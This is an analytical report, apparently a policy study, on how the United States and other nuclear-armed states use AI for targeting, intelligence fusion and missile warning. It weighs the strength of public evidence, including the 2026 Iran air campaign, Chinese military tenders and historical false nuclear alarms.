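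This is close to observed use, but the comparison overstates the software's effect. The 2003 cell worked in a real war against an enemy who was hiding, while the organisers of an exercise can choose the targets. The exercise cell also had better drones, networks and guided weapons, so AI cannot account for the whole hundredfold saving in staff. CSIS gives no rate of mistaken targets for either cell.

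Other claims about speed have less support. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. Together, those gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but CSIS reports no method for either figure.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day.

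Named officials with direct responsibility said that AI helped. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools were sifting "vast amounts of data in seconds" for his forces. The next day Stanley described how MSS combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture and identified the best-placed unit to attack each target. He later credited MSS with helping to strike all 13,000 targets. These statements are strong evidence that the military used the system, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed, because Stanley's office runs MSS and he gave the March account at a Palantir conference.

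Usage data support the claim that the war increased demand. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of MSS rose 89 per cent from one month to the next and unclassified use rose 38 per cent. Language-model use peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a day. Across 50,000 to 100,000 users, that is 200,000 to 400,000 tokens each a day. Few people type that many, so much of the volume probably came from software reading long documents or running automated tasks.

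The press claimed more than officials did. Pigman, writing for the news agency AFP, reported that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, but wrote that its central role "can be assumed". CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, but does not name the earlier campaign used for comparison. The Pentagon declined Breaking Defense's request for specific examples from Iran.

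The figure of 13,000 is the number of targets American forces hit, and nobody has published how many of them AI found. The White House count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Many of these sites, such as factories, are fixed, so American planners could have located them years earlier. A target list prepared before the war would also explain the busy first day. MSS may have done more to speed up the assignment of weapons to known targets than to find new ones. The hunt for Iran's mobile missile launchers is a more relevant test for nuclear deterrence than the total number of targets hit.

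### Targeting errors and civilian harm

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to Klare, the strike killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school.

Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. Klare calls it unclear, but he relays a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Both explanations could be true, because if a database wrongly lists a school as a barracks, software that draws on it can put the school on a target list, and a hurried reviewer may see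 no reason to object. Combining more sources helps catch such an error only if one of them has the correct information and someone notices it.

Critics worry most about that review. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, told the newspaper The National that human approval could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. Whitworth said Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss, a pace that would put pressure on reviewers. If a cell of 20 people divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

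Stanley replies that people made deadly mistakes long before AI, and that his office tests its algorithms diligently. He also says that people and machines checking each other should make fewer mistakes than either would alone. That is plausible for errors that a second look can catch, such as a mislabelled vehicle. Checking this claim would require error rates for strikes with and without AI, and none of the officials quoted here gave any.

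### Nuclear systems

US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has spoken of AI mainly as something it intends to use. In November 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said he wanted AI to speed up work on ISR products and on the status of his own forces. He hoped to give the president options, if asked, in minutes instead of "a couple of hours". Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, quotes those remarks and others from an Air Force symposium in March 2025, where Major General Ty Neuman, a senior planner for the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, proposed using AI to choose the fastest and safest route for an order from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it for predictive maintenance and to analyze cybersecurity data.

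Cotton revealed more in his Senate testimony later that month. He said the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions and that it needed data scientists to do so. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that adoption was incomplete, at least in what he could say publicly.

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) is the fullest public inventory of such uses. SIPRI published the survey in February, and it draws on official documents, technical reports and the press. It often says that AI "may have been" integrated into a system. The table sorts the survey's main American examples by the scale above.

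| Part of the nuclear enterprise | What Saalman reports | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists would use its models, partly for nuclear security work | Company announcement |
| Warhead stockpile | A government strategy covers AI for design, simulation, manufacturing and inspection | Official statement, partly about plans |
| Air Force NC3 equipment | An Air Force centre lists potential uses in radio receivers, terminals and presidential voice conferencing | Official statement of a possibility |
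| B-52 bomber | AI assists maintenance and planning; in 2023 the Air Force planned to add pods with AI-driven sensors | Official statements and trade press |
| B-2 bomber | AI is probably in use because the aircraft's needs resemble the B-52's | Inference |
| Minuteman III and Trident II missiles | Minuteman guidance does not learn or adapt; Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on Trident | No evidence of use |

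Most of these examples concern building, maintaining or operating American weapons. Only the sensor pods would clearly collect information about an opponent, and the B-52 also flies conventional missions. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI is entering the nuclear enterprise, but not that nuclear commanders rely on it to fuse intelligence.

Later statements have done little to change this. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said work was continuing on cybersecurity for NC3. They were judging the Pentagon's priorities from outside and could have missed a secret programme, but their view fits Cotton's use of the future tense. In August TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported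 that the Air Force wanted one AI interface for the 60 disconnected data systems used in Minuteman maintenance. In November Agahi still treated the integration of AI into NC3 as an open question.

Admiral Richard Correll, the current head of Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference that AI, autonomy and precision weapons were changing the threats the United States faces, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

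Missile defence may bring AI closer to nuclear decisions. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command-and-control system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll wrote that Strategic Command was working with Space Command on Golden Dome's requirements, including those for threat warning and attack assessment. AI adopted for the shield could therefore end up processing the same warning data that nuclear commanders use, though this is an inference from overlapping duties and neither source reports that it has happened.

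Some AI-processed imagery probably also reaches nuclear planners through conventional intelligence tools. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA Maven was available to every combatant command. Strategic Command is one of them, and it also relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. This too is an inference, because access to NGA Maven doesn't prove that Strategic Command uses it.

### Obstacles to adoption

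Pierson reports that analysts were still scanning much imagery by hand as of January 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm around MSS. Much of the imagery needed to train models is held in separate classified compartments that developers often cannot access, so they struggle to retrain a model when an opponent changes its camouflage. Purchasing rules make retraining harder still because they treat a model as finished software and freeze it once it is approved.

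Professional incentives also slow adoption. Analysts are personally accountable for judgements that may lead to military action, and they have little official guidance on how to treat a model's confidence score, so checking everything by hand is the safe choice. Pierson regards this as risk management rather than stubbornness, although she wants it to change. Given what happened in Minab, the caution has some merit.

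Pierson is arguing for faster adoption, so she has a reason to stress the gap, but as NGA's former director for analysis she also knows the work firsthand. Her account is compatible with the user numbers, since a hundred thousand people can open a shared map and use its language tools while the specialists who examine satellite images still work mostly by eye. She wrote before the Iran war, which may have changed analysts' habits.

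In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found problems in a wider effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, through which the Pentagon aims to link the sensors and commanders of all its services and allies. MSS is now a central part of that effort. According to CSIS's summary of the audit, the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. The services duplicated one another's projects, restrictive rules limited data sharing, and lessons from experiments did not spread widely. Feinberg's order of March 2026 put MSS under one office, which may reduce the duplication but does not by itself remove the limits on sharing data.

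Computing power is a newer constraint. Mazol said in September 2026 that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund secure, government-owned ones. Earlier that year, Stanley called keeping up with demand his "biggest fear", ahead of any adversary. The shortage could seriously hamper nuclear uses, because images and signals from an opponent's missile forces are among the data the United States is least likely to put on a commercial machine.

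## What shows that other nuclear-armed states are doing so?

China's programme is the best documented after the American one, because its armed forces publish many of their purchase requests. Israel has used AI to choose targets in war, and Britain, France and India have announced military AI programmes. But the evidence is weaker for uses closer to nuclear weapons, and none of it shows these states using modern AI to fuse intelligence for nuclear commanders.

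The gap in evidence partly reflects where research has focused. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that published work concentrated on the United States and that little was public about the nuclear systems of China, Russia, Britain and France. Saltini also wrote that all five states had already put AI into their NC3 systems, but that those systems had little in common with today's models, so this is not evidence that the states use newer AI.

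### Chinese contracts and tenders

The earliest detailed evidence dates from 2020. Saalman lists orders placed that year by the Strategic Support Force, which then ran the Chinese military's space and cyber units, and by institutes of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. The buyers wanted systems to analyse images, measure distances and fuse data from several sources, all to be built into satellites. In August 2020 the force also hired Beijing Uxsino Software to supply a "geospatial information perception and intelligent analysis subsystem".

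These contracts are good evidence of what the military wanted in 2020 but weaker evidence of what it has now, since China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in 2024 and Saalman reports no deliveries. A geospatial subsystem could serve a mapping office as easily as a missile unit. Saalman took most of these contracts from a 2021 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence.

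A later CSET report, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines a much larger set of documents: more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. One was for "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location", which is essentially intelligence fusion. Others were for software to support targeting, to forecast political unrest from news and social media, or to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests concerned finding American ships and submarines. The PLA also hopes that decision-support software will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

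Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the requests were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and their collection contains nothing classified. Software for nuclear command would almost certainly be classified, so its absence is uninformative. The requests are no longer online, and the study does not cite individual ones because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check the translations.

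A contract award is stronger evidence than a request because a supplier has agreed to deliver something. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, 1,222 of which won only one. That pattern fits a military trying out many suppliers better than one building a single Chinese equivalent of the Maven Smart System. There were about three requests for every award notice, but the PLA may not publish every award, so this ratio does not show what share of requests led to contracts.

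CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese specialists themselves worry about how the PLA collects and manages data, about its high-end sensors and about its weak testing standards. Fusion depends on all three areas. The criticism deserves some weight, though some of the specialists may be arguing for larger budgets.

### The PLA and DeepSeek

The clearest sign of recent adoption is the Chinese military's demand for language models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that the military had requested tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, found a dozen such tenders from 2025 and only one that named Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. Reuters could not verify all the tenders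 in Jamestown's collection. The Taipei Times (2025) printed the same Reuters reporting, so it adds no confirmation.

In April 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* went further and, based on three years of procurement documents, described the Chinese military as actively adopting commercial language models. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions, but it may not know who uses its models, because anyone can download them and run them on a closed network.

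It is less clear how the PLA uses these models. Saalman, citing a March 2025 press report, writes that it uses DeepSeek for non-combat support. In an earlier experiment, Strategic Support Force researchers connected a military AI system to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach the system about unpredictable human enemies. A model that summarises documents could help an intelligence analyst, but that task is very different from nuclear command.

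### Chinese satellites with AI on board

Saalman reports that in April 2022 China equipped its commercial Jilin-1 satellite with AI that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. It does not account for objects the software missed, and it depends heavily on how common the objects were in the test. If half the test images contained an object and the software found 90 per cent of them, the same error rates would make only about one detection in 500 correct in a search where one place in 10,000 holds an object. A system with the reported precision could therefore be useful for watching a known port but nearly useless for searching a province.

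The survey also claims that a Chinese satellite with AI tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022, and that details emerged in May 2024 of a radar satellite, Taijing-4 03, imaging the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. Saalman adds that this satellite probably belongs to a group of five with AI processors for identifying targets quickly. The article cited for both events is dated 11 April 2022, before either of them, so it cannot support these claims, though they may still be true.

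Even if both are true, they provide little evidence about nuclear forces. Norfolk is a fixed site, and an aircraft carrier is more than 300 metres long and usually surrounded by open water. A missile truck is far smaller, can move, and can park under trees.

According to SpaceNews, the Pentagon's annual report for 2024 described China as increasingly using satellites and AI to track American and allied forces and to make its strikes more precise. This account comes from a rival government, which has better intelligence than any outside researcher but also an interest in stressing the threat when it asks for money.

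### Chinese missile warning

China's early-warning network is the sensing system closest to its nuclear decisions, and there is good evidence that it is improving. China has infrared satellites that can report a launch within minutes, as well as large ground-based radars. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's report of December 2025, writes that the radars can probably detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away and pass the data to a command authority, perhaps in time for China to fire back before the warheads land. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the same Pentagon report as saying that the missiles China has loaded into its new silos are "very likely intended to support" an early-warning counterstrike.

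China has confirmed part of this. Its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), stated that the country was improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". This official admission is strong evidence that early warning is a priority, but it does not state that China would launch before an attack lands. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* likewise concludes that the wording does not confirm the American claims.

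The sentence does not mention AI either. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the warning systems that a launch-on-warning posture needs, including China's, and concludes that AI "has not yet been directly associated with these efforts". However, the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly researched AI that predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. In 2015 the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began work on deep learning for detecting targets and combining data from several radars. Such research could presumably improve missile warning, but neither project proves that the warning network uses it.

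*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes Chinese interest in military AI for early warning and command and control, in both conventional and nuclear forces. This is evidence only of interest. The PLA also has a motive for faster analysis, since a warning that arrives in four minutes leaves little time to check it by hand.

China's promises about human control leave room for AI in intelligence because they do not cover the software used to inform leaders of what is happening. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, as Saalman points out, China returned in the white paper to broader wording about human control over "relevant weapons systems".

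### When "may have" becomes "has"

The summary of Saalman's survey makes stronger claims about Chinese nuclear forces than the evidence in its main text supports. The summary lists decision-making and situational awareness in the H-6N and H-20 bombers among the things China "has integrated". The chapter on those aircraft says only that they "may have some level of AI inclusion", for example in combining data from their sensors.

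The summary and the main text also differ on missiles. According to the summary, China has integrated precision guidance in the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. According to the main text, AI pattern recognition "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. Saalman calls the longer-range DF-27 a prime candidate for AI because it reportedly carries a glide vehicle. The submarine-launched JL-2 and JL-3 do not appear in Chinese discussions of AI. Most of the survey's evidence on delivery systems is therefore inference from what AI could do for them.

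Chinese technical writing can also mislead because an article about AI in nuclear command may describe what its author thinks the United States is doing. Saalman notes that American systems feature prominently in Chinese papers on military AI, and that Chinese authors draw on Western studies. If an American analyst cites such an article as a sign of Chinese plans, the two countries can end up treating each other's fears as evidence for their own.

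### Russia

There is very little evidence about AI in Russia's nuclear intelligence. Su and colleagues found no clear official position on the subject. They cite Western studies reporting that Russian experts broadly agree that people should stay at the centre of nuclear decisions, and suggest that Russian military thinking is in line with this view for now. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, however, Russia has rejected discussion of "meaningful" human control and of degrees of human involvement.

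Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists data on ballistic missile launches among the conditions that bear on nuclear use. Missile warning therefore matters greatly to Russian decisions, but the doctrine does not describe the software that processes the data. Researchers appear to have published nothing on Russian purchases comparable to CSET's collections on Chinese purchases.

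The war in Ukraine offers better evidence, mostly about small drones. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a captured Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried a small computer so that it could find targets by itself. Although the report came from Russia's enemy, the recovered hardware is strong evidence that Russia uses computer vision in battle. But a drone that recognises a vehicle a few hundred metres ahead does not need to combine satellite images with radio intercepts, and tracking American submarines or missile sites is a far harder task.

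Ukraine's own drones are more directly linked to nuclear forces. Su and colleagues write that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. These attacks, by a state without nuclear weapons, are the best-documented connection between battlefield AI and Russia's nuclear forces.

### Britain and France

The British and French governments are open about wanting AI for military intelligence. In September 2025 the British defence ministry announced a partnership with Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, to speed up planning and targeting. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and has funded Artemis.IA, a French platform for analysing military data. These funded official programmes leave little doubt that both countries use or soon will use AI to analyse conventional intelligence, but the announcements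 do not cover nuclear forces.

In 2022 the two countries also joined the United States in a paper on responsible practices for nuclear-armed states, which commits them to keeping people in control of actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" could cover a fused intelligence picture as well as the launch order. But Su and colleagues observe that states have not yet specified which actions the phrase includes. It is unclear, for example, whether having an officer read an AI-generated summary and pass it to the prime minister would satisfy the commitment.

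Other official texts express concern about AI but don't settle that question, because a government can fear the technology and still quietly test it. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy warned of "machine-speed escalation", and a House of Lords committee concluded in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces. In January 2025 the French defence ministry's ethics committee called for clear chains of responsibility whatever task an AI system performs.

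Both countries rely mainly on submarines, so their nuclear forces would most naturally use intelligence fusion to help a submarine avoid the ships and aircraft searching for it. This is an inference from motive, and neither navy is likely to confirm it.

### India and Pakistan

India discusses military AI openly but says little about its nuclear uses. In 2018 a defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare as one field for AI but gave no details. In July 2022 the Department of Defence Production published a report that lists many military AI applications, including surveillance and intelligence, but does not contain the word "nuclear", according to Saalman.

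The strongest Indian evidence with a nuclear connection is about missile production. In February 2025 the director of a government missile laboratory said that it was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the Agni and Prithvi families, which can carry nuclear warheads. This ranks high as evidence because a responsible official was describing current work, but more efficient production does not help India locate Pakistani or Chinese launchers.

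Claims about Indian reconnaissance are less well supported. Saalman writes that India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, include a French AI processor that analyses aerial images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. India received its Rafales by 2022, but one article cited for the claim dates from November 2024 and reports an AI upgrade to the aircraft's reconnaissance pod. India would have needed to buy that upgrade separately, and Saalman does not show that it did. Saalman also reasons that India's older Mirage 2000s may have AI upgrades because France has added AI to its own aircraft.

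India has also reportedly negotiated with Russia for a long-range early-warning radar. Su and colleagues mention no AI in connection with it.

Su and colleagues write that during the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition, and that one strike hit Nur Khan air base, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Their source for the AI is a blog post from a Pakistani research institute. Pakistani analysts may have good information about missiles that landed in their country, but they also have reason to portray Indian weapons as reckless. Guidance software helps a missile reach a target that somebody has already chosen, so even if the claim is true, it does not show that India uses AI for intelligence fusion.

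Pakistan's air force opened an AI centre in 2020, and its diplomats have proposed detailed international rules for autonomous weapons. Pakistan, unlike India, also endorsed the 2024 international blueprint on military AI that calls for human control over nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a significant incentive to adopt faster AI, but it does not show that Pakistan has done so.

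### Israel and North Korea

Israel's wartime use of AI is the best documented outside the United States. Probasco and colleagues name two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, alongside Maven as examples of AI that supports military decisions. Press investigations during the war in Gaza described Gospel as recommending buildings to attack and Lavender as marking people as suspected militants. The Israeli military has publicised Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly, but disputes much of what journalists reported about Lavender. Israel's use of AI in targeting is well established because both official confirmation and independent reporting support it.

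None of this reveals anything about Israel's nuclear forces, which the government does not acknowledge. Su and colleagues found no clear Israeli position on AI and nuclear weapons, and Israel cannot easily publish one while refusing to confirm that it has such weapons. Gaza is also a poor model for a search for nuclear launchers, because it is a small territory that Israel has watched closely for decades, whereas a distant opponent's launchers may be spread over thousands of square kilometres.

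Most of the evidence about North Korea comes from the state itself. In March 2025 its official media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI and inspected a new reconnaissance drone said to track targets on land and at sea. The photographs show that the aircraft exist, but they cannot establish what software is on board or whether the drones could survive near South Korean air defences. North Korean scientists also publish papers on machine learning, which demonstrate competence but not military use.

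North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces allows it to use nuclear weapons before an expected attack, so it would benefit greatly from knowing when an attack is coming. However, it has few sensors of its own, which limits the data that AI could fuse to make that judgement.

### From a tender or a paper to a working system

A purchase request becomes a military capability only if a supplier wins the contract, delivers a product that passes its tests and persuades units to use it. Projects can fail at any stage. As an illustration, if half of them got through each of four stages, from award to regular use, only one request in 16 would produce a system that soldiers rely on. CSET's collections cover the request and the award, and public documents rarely cover the later stages.

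Technical papers are even weaker evidence that armed forces use the technology, because researchers at a military university publish partly to advance their careers. The papers are better evidence of what a country's engineers can do, and they set a rough lower limit on what armed forces with classified images could achieve.

The public record understates what states do because they keep some systems secret, especially in their nuclear forces. It also includes systems that do not exist or do not work as advertised, because companies exaggerate to win customers and governments exaggerate to impress rivals. A rival's military may repeat these claims because they help justify its own budget.

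The two errors affect different systems, so they do not cancel out. A government gains by advertising a drone it wants to export or a warning network it wants an attacker to fear, but it has strong reason to keep secret a method for finding an opponent's hidden launchers, because the opponent would change its routines. Outsiders are therefore likely to overestimate the advertised systems and to learn last about the tracking that matters most for nuclear deterrence.

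| State | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | Link to nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Thousands of AI tenders and awards, including data fusion and DeepSeek tools | Contracts and requests | Official interest in better early warning; AI in it unconfirmed |
| Russia | Attack drones with onboard target recognition in Ukraine | Observed use, reported by Ukraine | None shown |
| Britain | Partnership with Palantir on planning and targeting | Official statement | None shown; pledge of human control |
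| France | Defence AI agency and Artemis.IA data platform | Official statement and contract | None shown; pledge of human control |
| India | AI in the production of Agni and Prithvi missiles | Official statement | Direct, but concerns manufacturing |
| Pakistan | Air force AI centre | Official statement | Motive only; endorsed human control |
| Israel | Gospel and Lavender in Gaza | Observed use and official statement | None shown; arsenal unacknowledged |
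| North Korea | Drones displayed as AI-equipped | State claim with photographs | Motive only |

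## Can AI improve warning of a missile attack?

AI can probably improve missile warning by helping operators discard false detections and notice faulty equipment. It is less likely to give leaders much more time, because most of the time between a launch and a decision is taken up by human tasks rather than computer processing. Even with a better detector, a single alarm would not be reliable evidence of an attack, because a nuclear attack is so unlikely on any given day that almost every alarm will be false.

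### From a launch to a decision

The United States detects missiles with infrared satellites, which pick up the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and with ground radars, which detect the missile itself some minutes later. The first of these satellites, launched in 1970, belonged to the Defense Support Program. The Space Force retired the program's last two satellites in September 2026 (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) now does most of the infrared detection. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes a former head of Strategic Command calling SBIRS satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is moving to larger numbers of satellites in several orbits.

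The United States requires evidence of an attack from two independent kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology. The source of a false signal in an infrared camera, such as a glint of sunlight, is unlikely to produce a radar echo as well. The rule works only where both kinds of sensor have coverage. Hays points out that the United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, so radar confirmation of an attack from the south would be less certain.

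Officers then have to judge what the sensors have found. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a declassified Strategic Command manual from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. The manual divides warning into three tasks: picking out an event from noise such as the aurora or solar glare, deciding whether the event threatens anyone, and notifying command centres. Operators can miss fewer events by accepting more false reports, or the reverse, but according to the manual the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

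The right trade-off between speed and false alarms depends on who receives the warning. Troops within range of a short-range missile have so little time that their commanders accept more false alarms to get a faster warning. A warning to the president has to be unambiguous. An AI system tuned to protect troops in the Middle East would therefore be badly tuned for nuclear decisions, even if it used the same satellites.

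The table shows how an attack by Russian intercontinental missiles might unfold. The times come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. The last column is an assessment of where AI could plausibly help.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Where AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the exhaust and sends the data to warning centres | Finding faint or unusual launches |
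| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Removing false tracks; checking for faulty sensors |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and connect advisers | Very little, since the delay lies in reaching people |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Preparing summaries |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; computers update the predicted targets | Matching radar tracks to satellite tracks |
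| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Looking for innocent explanations |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order, and crews receive and verify it | Outside the warning task |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos | None |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | None |

In this sequence the president hears the options before the radars have confirmed the attack. The president could deliberate for seven minutes at most, and an interactive timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives only two or three. The decision is rushed mainly because missiles in silos could be destroyed before they are launched. American submarines would not begin firing until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads had landed.

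A missile fired by a submarine near the coast leaves far less time. Hays says only that warning could shrink to minutes. Defense and Freedom's *a doomsday timeline* (2017), a blog post, gives figures copied from a book on a Soviet attack. In its timeline, the first warnings arrive after two minutes, and warheads explode high above North America after seven to disrupt communications. The post is a weak source and describes a worst case, and warheads aimed at the ground would probably take longer. But seven minutes into Blair's sequence, staff would still be connecting the president's advisers. Blair also expected stealthy cruise missiles from Russian submarines to escape detection for their whole flight, so these might give no warning at all.

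### Software in the warning chain

Rule-based software already does much of the early work of identifying launches. Other programs do simpler but equally important jobs. According to the manual that Hayes analysed, the system sends each report over both a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so software must delete the second copy before anyone processes it as a new event.

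NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, used to keep military, commercial and government sensor data in separate systems. Its Pathfinder system merges data from more than 300 of these sensors, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). In September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado also accepted new ground software for processing satellite data, which Space Operations Command said would improve speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack.

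The clearest use of machine learning is removing false tracks. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that SBIRS satellites produced about 1,200 false alarms for every real missile launch. These are raw detections that operators sift, not warnings that reach a president. If Northrop Grumman's software removed 80 per cent of them, operators would have far fewer to sift, but about 240 would remain for each real launch.

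The figures do not show how many real missiles the software would wrongly reject. A Northrop director told the trade publication C4ISRNET that the program, trained on real-world data, would mark doubtful tracks for an operator to decide on rather than delete them. The director also said the problem keeps growing because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025. In November 2026, Agahi still described it by its development status in 2024, so it is uncertain whether warning crews use it.

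In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would fuse radar, satellite imagery and classified reports into "confidence-scored alerts" (Peck, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026). The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst for checking or feed an automated process. Peck describes the project as a tool for missile defence, where seconds matter because interceptors have to hit a missile in flight. In Blair's sequence, saving a few seconds of computing would hardly change how long the president has to decide. To save minutes, warning teams would have to reach a judgement sooner, or staff would have to contact the president sooner.

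### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing and stood down within minutes. Hays notes that they held a threat assessment conference but never escalated to the next step, a missile attack conference.

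AI that compared the screens with the raw sensor data would have caught the mismatch, but the officers caught it too. A model trained on simulated attacks might have made matters worse, because the exercise data were designed to look like a real attack and the model would probably have classified them as one. Exercises can also be confused with reality when launch orders are sent. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

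In June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, twice in four days, and the numbers kept changing. A failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar was corrupting routine test messages, so the field for the number of missiles no longer read zero. AI should handle this kind of fault well, because the counts changed implausibly and no sensor data supported them. Agahi lists the detection of malfunctioning sensors among AI's most useful roles in warning. In this case, though, an ordinary error check on the messages would have caught the fault.

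The most dangerous of the three alarms came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered its infrared sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new system, ground radars had detected no missiles, and he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five.

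A model trained on many such reflections might have rejected the signal, but the system was new and nobody had yet collected examples of that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Petrov's best argument was about American strategy, which a program that classifies infrared signals does not use. A broader AI system could use it, but only if its designers included it, and training on other scenarios might have led the system to rate a small first strike as plausible.

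### Why most alarms would be false

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, as well as on the sensor's accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack has a 1 in 10 million chance on any given day, that a sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that it never misses a real attack. Over 10 million days there would be about 10,000 false alarms and one real alarm. A single alarm would therefore have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, even though the sensor is right on 99.9 per cent of days.

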